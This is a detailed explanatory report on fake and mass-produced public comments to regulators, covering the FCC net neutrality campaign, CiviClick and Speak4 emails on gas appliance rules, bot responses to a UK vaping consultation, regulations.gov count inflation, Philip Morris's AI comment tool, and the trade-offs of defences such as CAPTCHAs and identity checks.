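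The 49 cents was supposed to pay for persuading people. An honest campaign has to place advertisements, reach people who might agree and get their permission, and most people who see an advertisement ignore it. Media Bridge told prospective clients on its website that a million dollars would most likely get them more than a million supporters, or a little under a dollar each. A lead generator that copied names from a list could charge for all this work without doing it. The 49-cent average also includes the intermediaries' share, so the companies that invented the consents may have received much less.

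Very little of the money can have paid for writing. The comments Media Bridge uploaded used either the template or one of a handful of prewritten statements, and Kao told Quartz that he could probably write a program to compose and submit the template comments in about an hour. Using a language model would have made the comments more varied but saved almost no money.

The student submitted 7.7 million comments for far less money than the industry spent, but they were much easier to recognise as fake. BuzzFeed News describes nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments supporting the rules, evidently the student's, with email addresses from a website that generates fake ones and some street addresses that did not exist. The industry paid for the names and addresses of real people, which would pass a quick check.

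Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that Century Strategies had instructed its contractors to verify people's identities and that the contractors had said they were doing so. That may well be true, but with such assurances each company in the chain could rely on the word of the one below without phoning any of the supposed supporters.

### Who paid for the fraud

Six companies settled with New York, three in 2021 and three in 2023. The payments below include smaller amounts that went to Colorado and the San Diego district attorney.

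| Company | Year | Fake comments | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| React2Media | 2021 | 329,000 | $550,000 | $1.67 |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | 250,000 | $150,000 | 60 cents |
| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Ifficient | 2023 | 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |
| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |

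The comments in the table add up to 9.2 million, more than the campaign's total, probably because some passed through two of the companies. Ifficient, for example, supplied responses from other lead generators.

The payments come to about $5 million, more than the industry spent on the comments. They look smaller given that LCX had also fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the federal agency for offshore energy, and Lead ID more than half a million responses in other campaigns. Fluent's $3.7 million was about 1.2 percent of the $310.7 million in revenue it reported for 2020. The 2021 settlements also required the companies to change how they run such campaigns.

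New York did not penalise the broadband companies, Broadband for America or the lobbying firm. Investigators found no evidence that the companies or the firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken state law. The investigators also found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, including complaints from people whose names appeared on comments. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) objects that the companies that paid for the campaign were neither named nor fined.

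The objection has some merit. The broadband companies did not have to meet the "should have known" standard that now applies to buyers of fake reviews. Under that standard, the complaints would have been strong evidence against them.

None of the six settlements involved the student, Media Bridge or Century Strategies.

### Influence on the decision

The FCC repealed the rules on 14 December 2017 in a 3–2 party-line vote. The fake comments probably did not change any of the votes. Pai had proposed the repeal himself. That month the FCC's general counsel wrote to New York's attorney general that the agency does not make policy "merely by tallying the comments", according to MediaPost.

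The FCC had an obvious reason to play down fake comments that were under investigation, but its previous decision on net neutrality also suggests that mass comment campaigns had little influence. In 2014 a conservative group, American Commitment, gathered nearly 800,000 comments against the proposed rules and claimed a "landslide". The FCC adopted strong rules anyway, also by three votes to two, with the Democrats in favour and the Republicans opposed. By the 2017 vote, the Republicans held the majority.

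The comments also gave Pai little political cover, which the industry had wanted more than votes. Reporters began finding people who had not sent the comments filed under their names almost as soon as the comment period opened, and the comments became a scandal before the vote.

The fake comments also obscured what real people had written. Kao found fewer than 800,000 comments that were neither copies nor part of a group. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found only three that clearly favoured repeal, so he estimated that 99.7 percent supported the rules. Kao had once worked for an FCC commissioner who championed net neutrality, but he published his data and code so that others could check the result. Cavanagh reported in *Tide of Comments to FCC Favored Net Neutrality, Analysis Finds* (2018) that a Stanford study of about 800,000 unique comments also found that they favoured net neutrality.

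People who write their own comments are not a representative sample of the public, and these figures leave out everyone who willingly signed a form letter. Still, Kao counted only about 8.6 million comments for repeal in the 300 largest groups. If his count and the attorney general's are both roughly right, the paid campaign supplied nearly all of those comments.

Fake comments on both sides also gave the FCC a reason to disregard the genuine ones. Kao criticised the commission's majority for using irregularities in the record to dismiss public opinion in its draft decision. The dismissal suited the industry, which already had the votes it needed.

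## The campaign against Southern California's gas heater rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in greater Los Angeles, rejected two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, an advocacy platform based in Washington, D.C. Newspapers and legislators later described the emails as AI-generated. Three people whose names were on the emails told the district they knew nothing about them. Nobody has established how many others would say the same, or whether a language model wrote any of the text.

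### The rules and the board

Gas heaters give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In October 2024 the district's staff proposed requiring zero-emission heaters in all new buildings from 2026 and in existing homes later, but they dropped that requirement after industry objected. LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances* describes the version that reached the board. That version would require zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. People could still buy gas heaters, but manufacturers would pay a fee on them and probably pass it on to customers. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

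Ten of the board's 13 members are elected officials, such as mayors and city councillors, so they have more reason than the FCC's commissioners to worry about angry letters from voters. The board also receives far fewer comments than the FCC. An agenda item usually draws no more than a handful, according to a February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

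### How the campaign worked

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant in Southern California, hired CiviClick to help defeat the rules. Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, a magazine for political consultants. Both men had reason to make the campaign sound effective, but the article is the most detailed account by the people who ran it.

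CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from what Clevinger called "our database of advocates". The messages focused on what the rules would cost a household. Partway through the campaign, the district amended its proposal, and staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. Klink and CiviClick started again and got three times as many emails, which would mean roughly 5,000 in the first round and 15,000 in the second. To produce that many, about 4 percent of the people contacted would have had to send an email, or fewer if some wrote twice.

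An honest campaign could conceivably have achieved those numbers, and Klink said the aim was "real emails from real voters". But Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. A company that has promised a certain number of supporters has a problem if too few people agree, and the lead generators in the net neutrality campaign solved it by fabricating consent.

The district's staff grew suspicious and examined the emails' wording and technical data, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Canary Media reporter Alison Takemura writes in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that their findings included an email thanking Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several others in different people's names that came from a single CiviClick address.

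The shared address is weaker evidence than it looks, because a platform may well send all its users' messages from one address, whether or not the users agreed to them. The thank-you to Nastri suggests that nobody who knew the subject had read that email before it went out, but a real resident can also send a prewritten letter without reading it closely.

### Whether a language model wrote the emails

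CiviClick sells a tool that can generate such emails. Futurism quotes the company's advertising for an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" text. In the sponsored article, Clevinger contrasted the campaign's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters that most platforms send.

Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, as Takemura reports, though he confirmed that clients can use it to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, does not believe him. Clevinger has an obvious interest in denying it, but personalised text doesn't prove that AI was used, since the net neutrality template produced more than a million differently worded comments without a language model.

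The Los Angeles Times wrote that a platform "powered by artificial intelligence" had generated the messages, but that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. By June 2026, an association of California counties and several other local government groups were telling legislators, less carefully, that a consultant had "used AI tools" to generate the 20,000 emails and that "many" of the people the district asked had denied knowing about them. Their letter appears in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public comments. The district never concluded that a language model wrote the emails, and only three of the people it asked had denied knowing about them.

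Better evidence may be available, because reporters have already obtained the emails through public records requests. Someone could search them for a template, as Jeff Kao did with the net neutrality comments, and finding one would support Clevinger. If the search found no template, a detector's results might help, but only if the researchers knew its false positive rate on similar emails. CiviClick's own records of what its software did would be more reliable than either test.

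### What five replies can show

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent a comment or authorised anyone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they had no knowledge of theirs.

Three out of five is 60 percent, but so small a sample is compatible with almost anything. Suppose the five were a random selection from all the people named, and that a share *p* of those people had never agreed to the message. The chance of getting at least three denials in five replies is then:

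10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If 15 percent of the emails were false, three or more denials would turn up about one time in 40. If 95 percent were false, three or fewer denials would be about as rare. Statisticians conventionally rule out percentages that would make the result even rarer, which leaves a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 95 percent, or 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

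Even that range is too narrow, because the five were the 3 percent who answered, not a random sample. People whose names had been stolen might have been angry enough to reply, while people who had sent the email might have seen no need. But people whose names had been stolen might also have been less likely to reply, if they had never heard of the rules and took the district's message for spam. Invented people with invented addresses could not reply.

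Small differences in who replies would be enough to produce the district's result from very different campaigns:

| | A quarter of the emails false | Three-quarters of the emails false |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted who never agreed | 43 | 129 |
| Of these, replied with a denial | 3 (7.0%) | 3 (2.3%) |
| People contacted who did agree | 129 | 43 |
| Of these, replied with a confirmation | 2 (1.6%) | 2 (4.7%) |

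Without assumptions about the 167 people who did not reply, the replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were false. Takemura quotes the district's spokesperson, Rainbow Yeung, who rightly said the replies "did not allow us to draw a definitive conclusion" about the whole batch. If the three people remembered correctly, though, the campaign sent some emails without the named person's knowledge.

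Contacting more people in the same way would not help much, since most of them would not answer either. A smaller sample would settle the matter if nearly everyone in it replied. The district or a newspaper could pick 100 names at random, then phone, write and knock on doors until 90 people had answered. If 54 of the 90 denied sending anything, the same 60 percent as before, then between 54 and 64 of the 100 emails would be false, depending on the ten who never answered. After allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole batch would be between about 44 and 73 percent. That range is wide, but it would rule out both the possibility that the false emails were a few careless mistakes and the possibility that every email was false.

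Estimating what share of the emails was false requires a random sample. An anonymous website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets people search for their own names among those on the comments. It may turn up more denials, but people who find nothing wrong have little reason to report it, so the results could not show that share.

### Who paid

Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. In the sponsored article, Clevinger referred to "Matt and his client" without naming the client, and praised Klink for raising the money.

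Some suspect the gas industry of funding the campaign because of Klink's other work. Besides running his own firm, Klink Campaigns, he is a partner at California Strategies, one of the state's largest lobbying firms. Its clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), a leading public opponent of the rules. But California Strategies has more than 100 clients, according to lobbying records cited in Government Technology. They include the California Apartment Association, which represents landlords, who also buy water heaters. Klink may just as well have been working for someone else through his own firm. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that even the environmental groups accusing the industry concede that nobody knows who funded the campaign.

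### Whether the emails decided the vote

Klink said in the sponsored article that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said "we won by one vote". If one of the seven opponents had switched sides, the board would have split 6–6. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Carlos Rodriguez, the mayor pro tem of Yorba Linda, voted no and said some constituents were ready to run him out of town over the rules, according to Legal Planet.

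When the Los Angeles Times asked Klink about the emails, he described them more modestly, as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. He had a reason to play down the emails to a newspaper investigating them, but the wider opposition was real. About 250 people attended the board meeting in person or online, and many opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to sue if the board passed the rules.

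LAist reports that SoCalGas employees and a consultant for the business coalition BizFed also sent local officials prewritten letters opposing the rules. Its report draws on records obtained by the Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of the gas industry. An official in Norco received a sample letter from SoCalGas, and the city sent it back as its own. Chino, La Verne, Lake Forest and Loma Linda sent the district nearly identical letters drafted by the BizFed consultant. Some cities passed resolutions against a "ban" on gas heaters that was no longer in the proposal.

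Real officials agreed to send these letters, so they were not falsely attributed. But the letters used template text, and someone who received only one could not have known who wrote it. They may have influenced the board more than the emails did, because ten of its members are elected officials who know and work with the signers. The board was under so much pressure from different sources that nobody can say how the vote would have gone without CiviClick.

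### The Bay Area emails

The evidence of false names is stronger in a smaller campaign around San Francisco. In 2023, the Bay Area Air District adopted a rule that would stop sales of most new gas water heaters for homes from January 2027. In 2025, its board members received emails expressing concern about costs and asking the district for more economic studies of its rules. The emails came through Speak4, another advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI.

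The Energy and Policy Institute obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request. Reporters for the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* then asked people named on the emails whether they had sent them. At least ten had not consented, according to Sierra Club (2026). One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said the experience felt "like someone is cyberhacking me".

At least 10 of the 85 Bay Area emails were false, or about 12 percent, regardless of what the people the reporters did not reach would have said. For the South Coast emails, the minimum is three out of 20,000. The Bay Area reporters therefore learned more from a far smaller campaign, but that campaign used a different company's platform, so their result is not evidence of whether CiviClick was honest. In both campaigns, the only public evidence that AI wrote the emails is the platform's advertising.

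*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a business association, paid Speak4. According to lobbying records, the oil company Chevron, a member of the council, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while it was campaigning against the water heater rule. Neither Chevron nor the council has explained what the money was for. The Chronicle exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them and better evidence that it supported the council after the exposure.

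The Bay Area rule survived, but on 4 November 2026 the board delayed it by a year, to January 2028, and exempted low-income owners and homes without enough space or electrical capacity, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). The board's chair, Lynda Hopkins, said members had raised questions about cost in May. They knew by then that some of the emails were forged, so they evidently had other reasons to worry about cost.

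### The North Carolina pipeline emails

CiviClick also delivered the emails in a dispute over a gas pipeline in North Carolina, and in that case the company behind the campaign is known. Williams, which operates the Transco pipeline, wanted to add 24 miles of pipe between Winston-Salem and Greensboro. A federal agency decides whether to approve such projects, but companies and their opponents both seek resolutions from local governments to show that the public supports them.

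In July 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving near-identical emails in favour of the project. One commissioner, Dan Besse, counted between 1,000 and 1,500, some of which arrived at three in the morning. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that Besse and the board's chairman, Don Martin, wrote back to some of the senders. "They didn't know who Transco was," Martin told a Williams employee at a public meeting, "and they wanted to know why I was sending them emails."

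The employee, Mike Atchie, apologised and said Williams had asked friendly "groups" to contact the commissioners. When Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to the specific message about Transco, Atchie said they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". A Williams spokesperson said instead that each resident had visited a web page, had been able to check a draft and had personally sent the email, and suggested that some might have forgotten.

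If Atchie was right, people may sincerely deny sending a comment even though the campaign did not invent their consent. A person ticks a box in favour of affordable energy, and months later a message about a particular pipeline goes out in that person's name. The comment is still falsely attributed because the person never agreed to it, even if the organisers call the ticked box permission. The "database of advocates" in California might contain people who signed up in a similar way, which is one reason to ask CiviClick for the exact wording they accepted.

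Clevinger told Soraghan that an unnamed third company had used CiviClick on Williams's behalf. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone," he said. "We're a conduit." A month earlier, in the sponsored article about California, Clevinger had taken credit for CiviClick's "planning and execution" of the outreach. The two campaigns may have involved different services, but CiviClick is more than a conduit when it finds the supporters and guarantees the results.

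The emails' near-identical wording is no evidence that a language model wrote them, and it helped expose the campaign. In August 2025 the four Republicans and three Democrats on the Forsyth board voted unanimously to ask the federal agency to deny the permit unless Williams resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the sloppy emails had not caused that result but had not helped. Neighbouring Guilford County had passed a milder resolution in June, before the emails began. WFAE (2025) reported that Davidson County, which had supported the pipeline in 2024, turned against it in December 2025 unless Williams addressed environmental concerns. Its chair gave residents' concerns as the reason.

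### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026 environmental groups publicly asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate the South Coast emails (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, 2026). Mary Nichols, a former head of the state's air agency, also called for an investigation in a newspaper commentary, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*. When Takemura wrote about the case in March, neither office had opened a formal investigation.

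Prosecutors could answer questions that the district cannot, because they could demand Klink's contract and CiviClick's records of who visited its pages, what those people agreed to and which software wrote the messages. New York's investigators took nearly four years to trace the net neutrality comments using emails and company records.

Nastri told the South Coast district's board in March that staff were considering a "more aggressive" check of the existing emails and a secure website for future comments. The district may also require every commenter to prove they are human. That would stop some automated posting but would not reveal whether a real person was using someone else's name. Plummer, who opposes the campaign, worries that such barriers will discourage ordinary people from taking part. The rejected rules went back to a committee, and by March the district had set no date for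 reconsidering them.

### California's new law

The South Coast emails also led to legislation. In February 2026 Christopher Cabaldon, a Democratic state senator and former mayor, introduced SB 1159. The original bill mainly stated that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on public meetings, records and rulemaking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that no agency treated them as such, so the bill's effect was unclear.

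Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials could dismiss unwelcome comments by claiming a machine wrote them, or pry into commenters' identities to check. Californians have the right to comment at local meetings under an alias, and an agency that checked every name would take that right away.

The committee answered part of this objection with two amendments in June. One lets people use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than a person ordinarily would. The other bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Neither house recorded a vote against the bill on final passage, and the governor signed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027.

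The new ban fills a gap left by California's older law on bots, which covers attempts to sell something or influence an election but not attempts to sway an air quality board's vote. But SB 1159 sets no penalty for breaking the ban, and it covers false names only when the sender uses AI. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is unlikely to cover a program that pastes names from a spreadsheet into a form letter. Someone who used 20,000 people's names that way would have to be prosecuted under other laws, such as those on fraud or identity theft. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails either.

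SB 1159 also lets agencies check submissions with the detection tools that large AI developers must offer under another California law. The committee describes these as tools for identifying generated images, audio and video, but the South Coast campaign consisted of emails.

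## Mass responses without original text: a British vaping consultation and American dockets of 2026

A campaign can flood a public consultation without writing any text. In late 2023 the British government received about 91,000 suspicious responses that consisted entirely of ticked boxes. Until September 2026, anyone could add up to 999,999 comments to the official total for an American proposal by typing a number into a form. Text detectors have nothing to examine in such cases, so investigators need other evidence, such as the timing and origin of the responses.

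### The British vaping consultation

From October to December 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on a proposed lifelong ban on selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, and on proposed restrictions on vapes, including disposable ones. The online form had tick-box questions and 27 boxes for written comments, and people could skip nearly all of it.

The department received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835 of them as automated. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) briefly explains why. The data in these responses did not match the route a person takes when filling in the form by hand, and many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses.

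The department excluded the flagged responses and analysed the other 27,921. Of those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6 percent wanted restrictions and 18 percent did not. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, public health researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, worked out what the result would have been otherwise. Their paper appeared in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes it in detail. If the department had counted every response, 81.3 percent would have opposed restrictions. The percentages imply that about 26,800 genuine respondents answered this question, of whom about 4,800 were opposed:

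(4,800 + 90,800) ÷ (26,800 + 90,800) = 81.3%

The government had already published the number of flagged responses in January 2024, and *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of industry lobbying, had also mentioned it. Maani and Gilmore added details of the responses' contents, obtained through a freedom of information request. None included written text. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Nearly all gave social media as the place where the respondent had heard about the consultation.

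The researchers could not check whether the department had classified the responses correctly. It refused their first request, for all the responses, because of the cost, and a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released the answers but not the technical records.

Those records matter because identical answers can come from real people. If an advocacy platform let supporters object to a ban with one click and forwarded their answers from its own servers, it would also produce thousands of duplicates from a few IP addresses. Fakery is the more likely explanation here, because an organiser with 90,000 real supporters would want ministers to know about them, and no such organiser is known. Still, the department said it had identified the fakes "unambiguously", and outsiders cannot confirm a claim that strong.

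Nobody has established who sent the responses or whether anyone paid for them. Maani and Gilmore point to earlier tobacco industry campaigns, and to a consultation on plain cigarette packaging in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from organised campaigns. That is a precedent for the number of responses but not for automation, since real people can take part in an organised campaign.

The choice of target also suggests that the sender was not a cigarette maker. The flagged responses dealt only with disposable vapes, not with the plan to phase out tobacco sales. Of the respondents who declared a link to the tobacco industry and answered the question, 64 percent supported restrictions on disposables. A company that made or sold disposable vapes had a clearer motive, but that does not show that any company paid for the responses. The sender may not have been a business. A student with no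 known client sent 7.7 million of the fake net neutrality comments.

The consultation form asked everyone about links to the tobacco industry but not about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend more explicit questions about conflicts of interest. These would help officials weigh responses from lobbyists who answer honestly, but they would not stop a bot programmed to tick "no".

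#### The "AI bots" headlines

Much of the press coverage attributed the responses to AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, reported that "artificial intelligence bots" had created them. As Bot Mutiny points out, the Guardian reported what was thought to be "the first coordinated attempt to use AI" against British health policy. Maani and Gilmore do not name a technology, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the responses "bot-generated" without mentioning AI.

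A bot is any program that acts automatically on a website. A simple script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times, and that task involves no text for a language model to write. Someone may have asked a chatbot for help with the script, but there is no evidence of that either.

The department told the Guardian that its controls "worked effectively in this case", which is fair for the responses it caught. But the campaign was crude. Maani said that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", and warned that later campaigns may be harder to catch.

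Ireland's health department ran a vaping consultation at almost the same time and received 15,821 responses. According to The Irish Times' *vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), the department had not collected identifying information, so it could not tell whether any response was fraudulent. It had asked only for the views of people living in Ireland and took respondents' word that they did, even though an American lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry had publicised the consultation.

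### Comments on an American retirement rule

In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a Trump administration proposal on 401(k) accounts, the retirement savings plans offered by US employers. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises the findings. The comments apparently followed five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died. Reporters tried to contact dozens of the people named, and in five cases people said that they or their relatives had not sent the comments.

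The comments submitted in dead people's names are better evidence than the denials, because a living person may forget ticking a box on a website, but someone who died before the proposal appeared cannot have agreed to support it. Neither finding shows what share of the 12,000 comments were false, since the people reporters reached were not a random sample, as with the five replies in Southern California.

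More than 30,000 submissions opposed the proposal that the campaign supported, so opponents would have outnumbered supporters by more than two to one even if every comment had been genuine. The opponents gave details such as their city or email address, while the supporters' comments had no signature or personal information. That difference is suspicious but not conclusive, because an honest organiser's form may leave out such details.

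Bloomberg's reporters contacted more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that had backed the rule, and none said it knew who was behind the comments. The 12,000 comments used five templates, an average of 2,400 comments per template. A language model could have worded each comment differently, but whoever organised the campaign evidently did not think it worthwhile.

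### The comment counter on regulations.gov

Regulations.gov shows how many comments an agency has received on each docket, the agency's file on a proposal. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* how anyone could inflate that total. A commenter who attached a file could say it contained comments from several people and enter how many. The website accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the total. When the two researchers tried this on a docket of the federal Bureau of Land Management, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

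The question was presumably meant to let a group that uploaded a petition with 20,000 signatures have all of them counted. But the website did not check the number entered against the file, so a person could claim many nonexistent supporters without inventing any names.

Several reporters relied on these totals when they cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The docket shows 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted, and Marcum and Haddad treat the lower figure as the true count. Even that number is exceptionally high, since Marcum and Paine found that proposals on regulations.gov rarely draw 100,000 published comments.

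An inflated total makes a proposal look controversial but does not show which side the comments are on, so it would be of little use to a company that wants to seem to have public support. It could be more useful to opponents of a rule, if journalists assume that most comments in a large response are objections.

Marcum and Haddad used archived copies of the website's code to date the repair. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Six days later it added a note saying that the total includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still shows more than a million comments received and 4,477 posted.

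To check whether other people had used the loophole, the researchers took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of them, the numbers of comments received and posted were close. But a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft had 656,575 comments listed as received and 4 posted, and a Copyright Office rule on royalty payments had 91,510 listed as received and none posted. The researchers cannot prove that anyone inflated these totals, though they could think of no other explanation. Few people would gain from faking public interest in aircraft maintenance, so typing errors or pranks seem at least as likely as a campaign.

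A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have an innocent cause, because the EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its docket on which waters federal pollution law protects closed in October, after the repair, with 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. Forty-seven of the posted records each represented a mass comment campaign. Published counts, such as the yearly figures that Marcum and Paine compiled, therefore avoid this kind of inflation but leave out many genuine form letters.

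### Two European tobacco consultations

People who dislike a consultation's result sometimes suspect fakery on much weaker evidence. A European Commission consultation on higher tobacco taxes received 18,480 responses, most of them hostile. Impact Unfiltered, a consultancy that campaigns against the tobacco industry, told Politico that thousands of responses used terms the industry had created, such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* adds that thousands of largely anonymous responses arrived in the final hours, along with some believed to be falsely attributed to public health experts. David Boublil, a tax official at the Commission, said some responses were probably coordinated.

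The Critic's opinion article *Disengaging from the stakeholders* rejects the accusation. It relies on research by Clearing the Air, a website about safer alternatives to smoking, whose journalists used language models to analyse the published responses. They found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. Each of the two phrases appeared in fewer than 1,500 responses, although Impact Unfiltered had claimed more than 6,000. Respondents also had to open an account with an email address and pass a second verification step, even if they kept their names off the public page.

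Both sides have an interest in the answer, but the responses are public, so a neutral researcher could count the phrases and plot when the responses arrived. The phrases are weak evidence, though, because "illicit trade" is a common term for the black market and people who vape may well have read about "harm reduction".

Clearing the Air's main finding is also limited. A lack of repetition makes copied letters unlikely, but it does not rule out generated text, because a language model can word every response differently. The alleged false names are the most promising lead, because reporters could ask the experts whether they had written the responses. The account requirement does not settle that question, since someone with a working email address can give another person's name.

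Boublil spoke of coordination, which does not require bots. Clearing the Air accepts that retailers and consumers urged one another to respond and occasionally suggested what to write. Environmental groups have done this on a far larger scale. By Clearing the Air's count, 99.9 percent of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 consultation on corporate governance came through copy-and-paste forms from groups such as Friends of the Earth. No public evidence so far shows that bots sent the responses on tobacco tax.

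#### Philip Morris's writing tool

The evidence of generated text is much better for a 2026 consultation on the EU's rules for tobacco products and advertising, and the sponsor is known. Two Dutch news organisations, Pointer and NOS, analysed more than 65,000 of about 88,000 responses and concluded that a language model had written 22,500 of those analysed, or 35 percent. They traced most of these to a tool provided by Philip Morris International, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group.

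Philip Morris promoted the tool through posters in tobacco shops, emails to customers and advertisements on the website of IQOS, its heated tobacco brand. The campaign was called "Your Voice Your Choice", and the company's name appeared in small print. Users answered a few questions about what they smoked and which issues mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person response ready to submit. Only one of the eleven issues on offer favoured stricter rules, and at least 50 responses contained objections that their users had not chosen.

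In the Netherlands, generated text accounted for nearly three-quarters of responses, according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's* (2026). DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) describes hundreds of fake "citizen" responses, but the users were apparently real customers who chose to take part. They resemble the trampoline company's customers who let a language model word their objections. The Commission could not see that thousands of differently worded personal statements came from one company's list of arguments. Where the tool added its own arguments, the response did not fairly represent the user's opinion.

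The company defended itself by saying, "We are committed to facilitating participation" (Torbidoni, 2026). A writing tool can help people who would struggle to compose a response to a proposed law. But this tool offered ten objections for every reason to support the rules, so helping those people is unlikely to have been its main purpose.

The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the country's ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. The ruling did not settle whether a company may write citizens' opinions for them. In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve (2026) names British American Tobacco as the user of a similar tool.

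### Defences and their costs

Agencies have several ways to make responses harder to fake, but most of them also put off some real people.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on each IP address | One computer sending thousands of responses | Campaigns that use many connections | People who share a connection |
| CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software | Simple scripts | Hired people and more capable software | People with poor eyesight or little experience online |
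| Confirmation email | Invented addresses, or real ones used without permission | False names attached to a working address | People who miss the email or have no address |
| Identity check | Most invented or copied names | Real people recruited by a hidden sponsor | People who lack documents or need anonymity |
| Grouping of near-identical texts | Copies and templates that look like separate opinions | Campaigns with varied wording | People whose own additions go unread |

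A rate limit is the least intrusive of these for someone responding from home. If an agency accepted ten responses an hour from each IP address, a script on one computer could send no more than 240 a day. But if 30 people stayed after a public meeting in a library to respond over its wifi, 20 of them would have to wait or give up. Maani and Gilmore think rate limits and CAPTCHAs can make automated campaigns more difficult, but note that the incentive to influence consultations will remain.

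Unlike CAPTCHAs, confirmation emails can alert victims of impersonation. Many of the false net neutrality comments carried email addresses from a data breach. If the FCC had written to those addresses, people would have learned at once that someone was using their names. However, an agency that discards every unconfirmed comment will also discard some from people whose confirmation email went to a spam folder.

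Identity checks protect best against false names but also damage anonymity the most. A factory worker who wants to tell a regulator that their employer ignores a safety rule may stay silent if commenting requires a passport or driving licence. Such checks would also have made no difference to Philip Morris's campaign, because real people submitted the responses.

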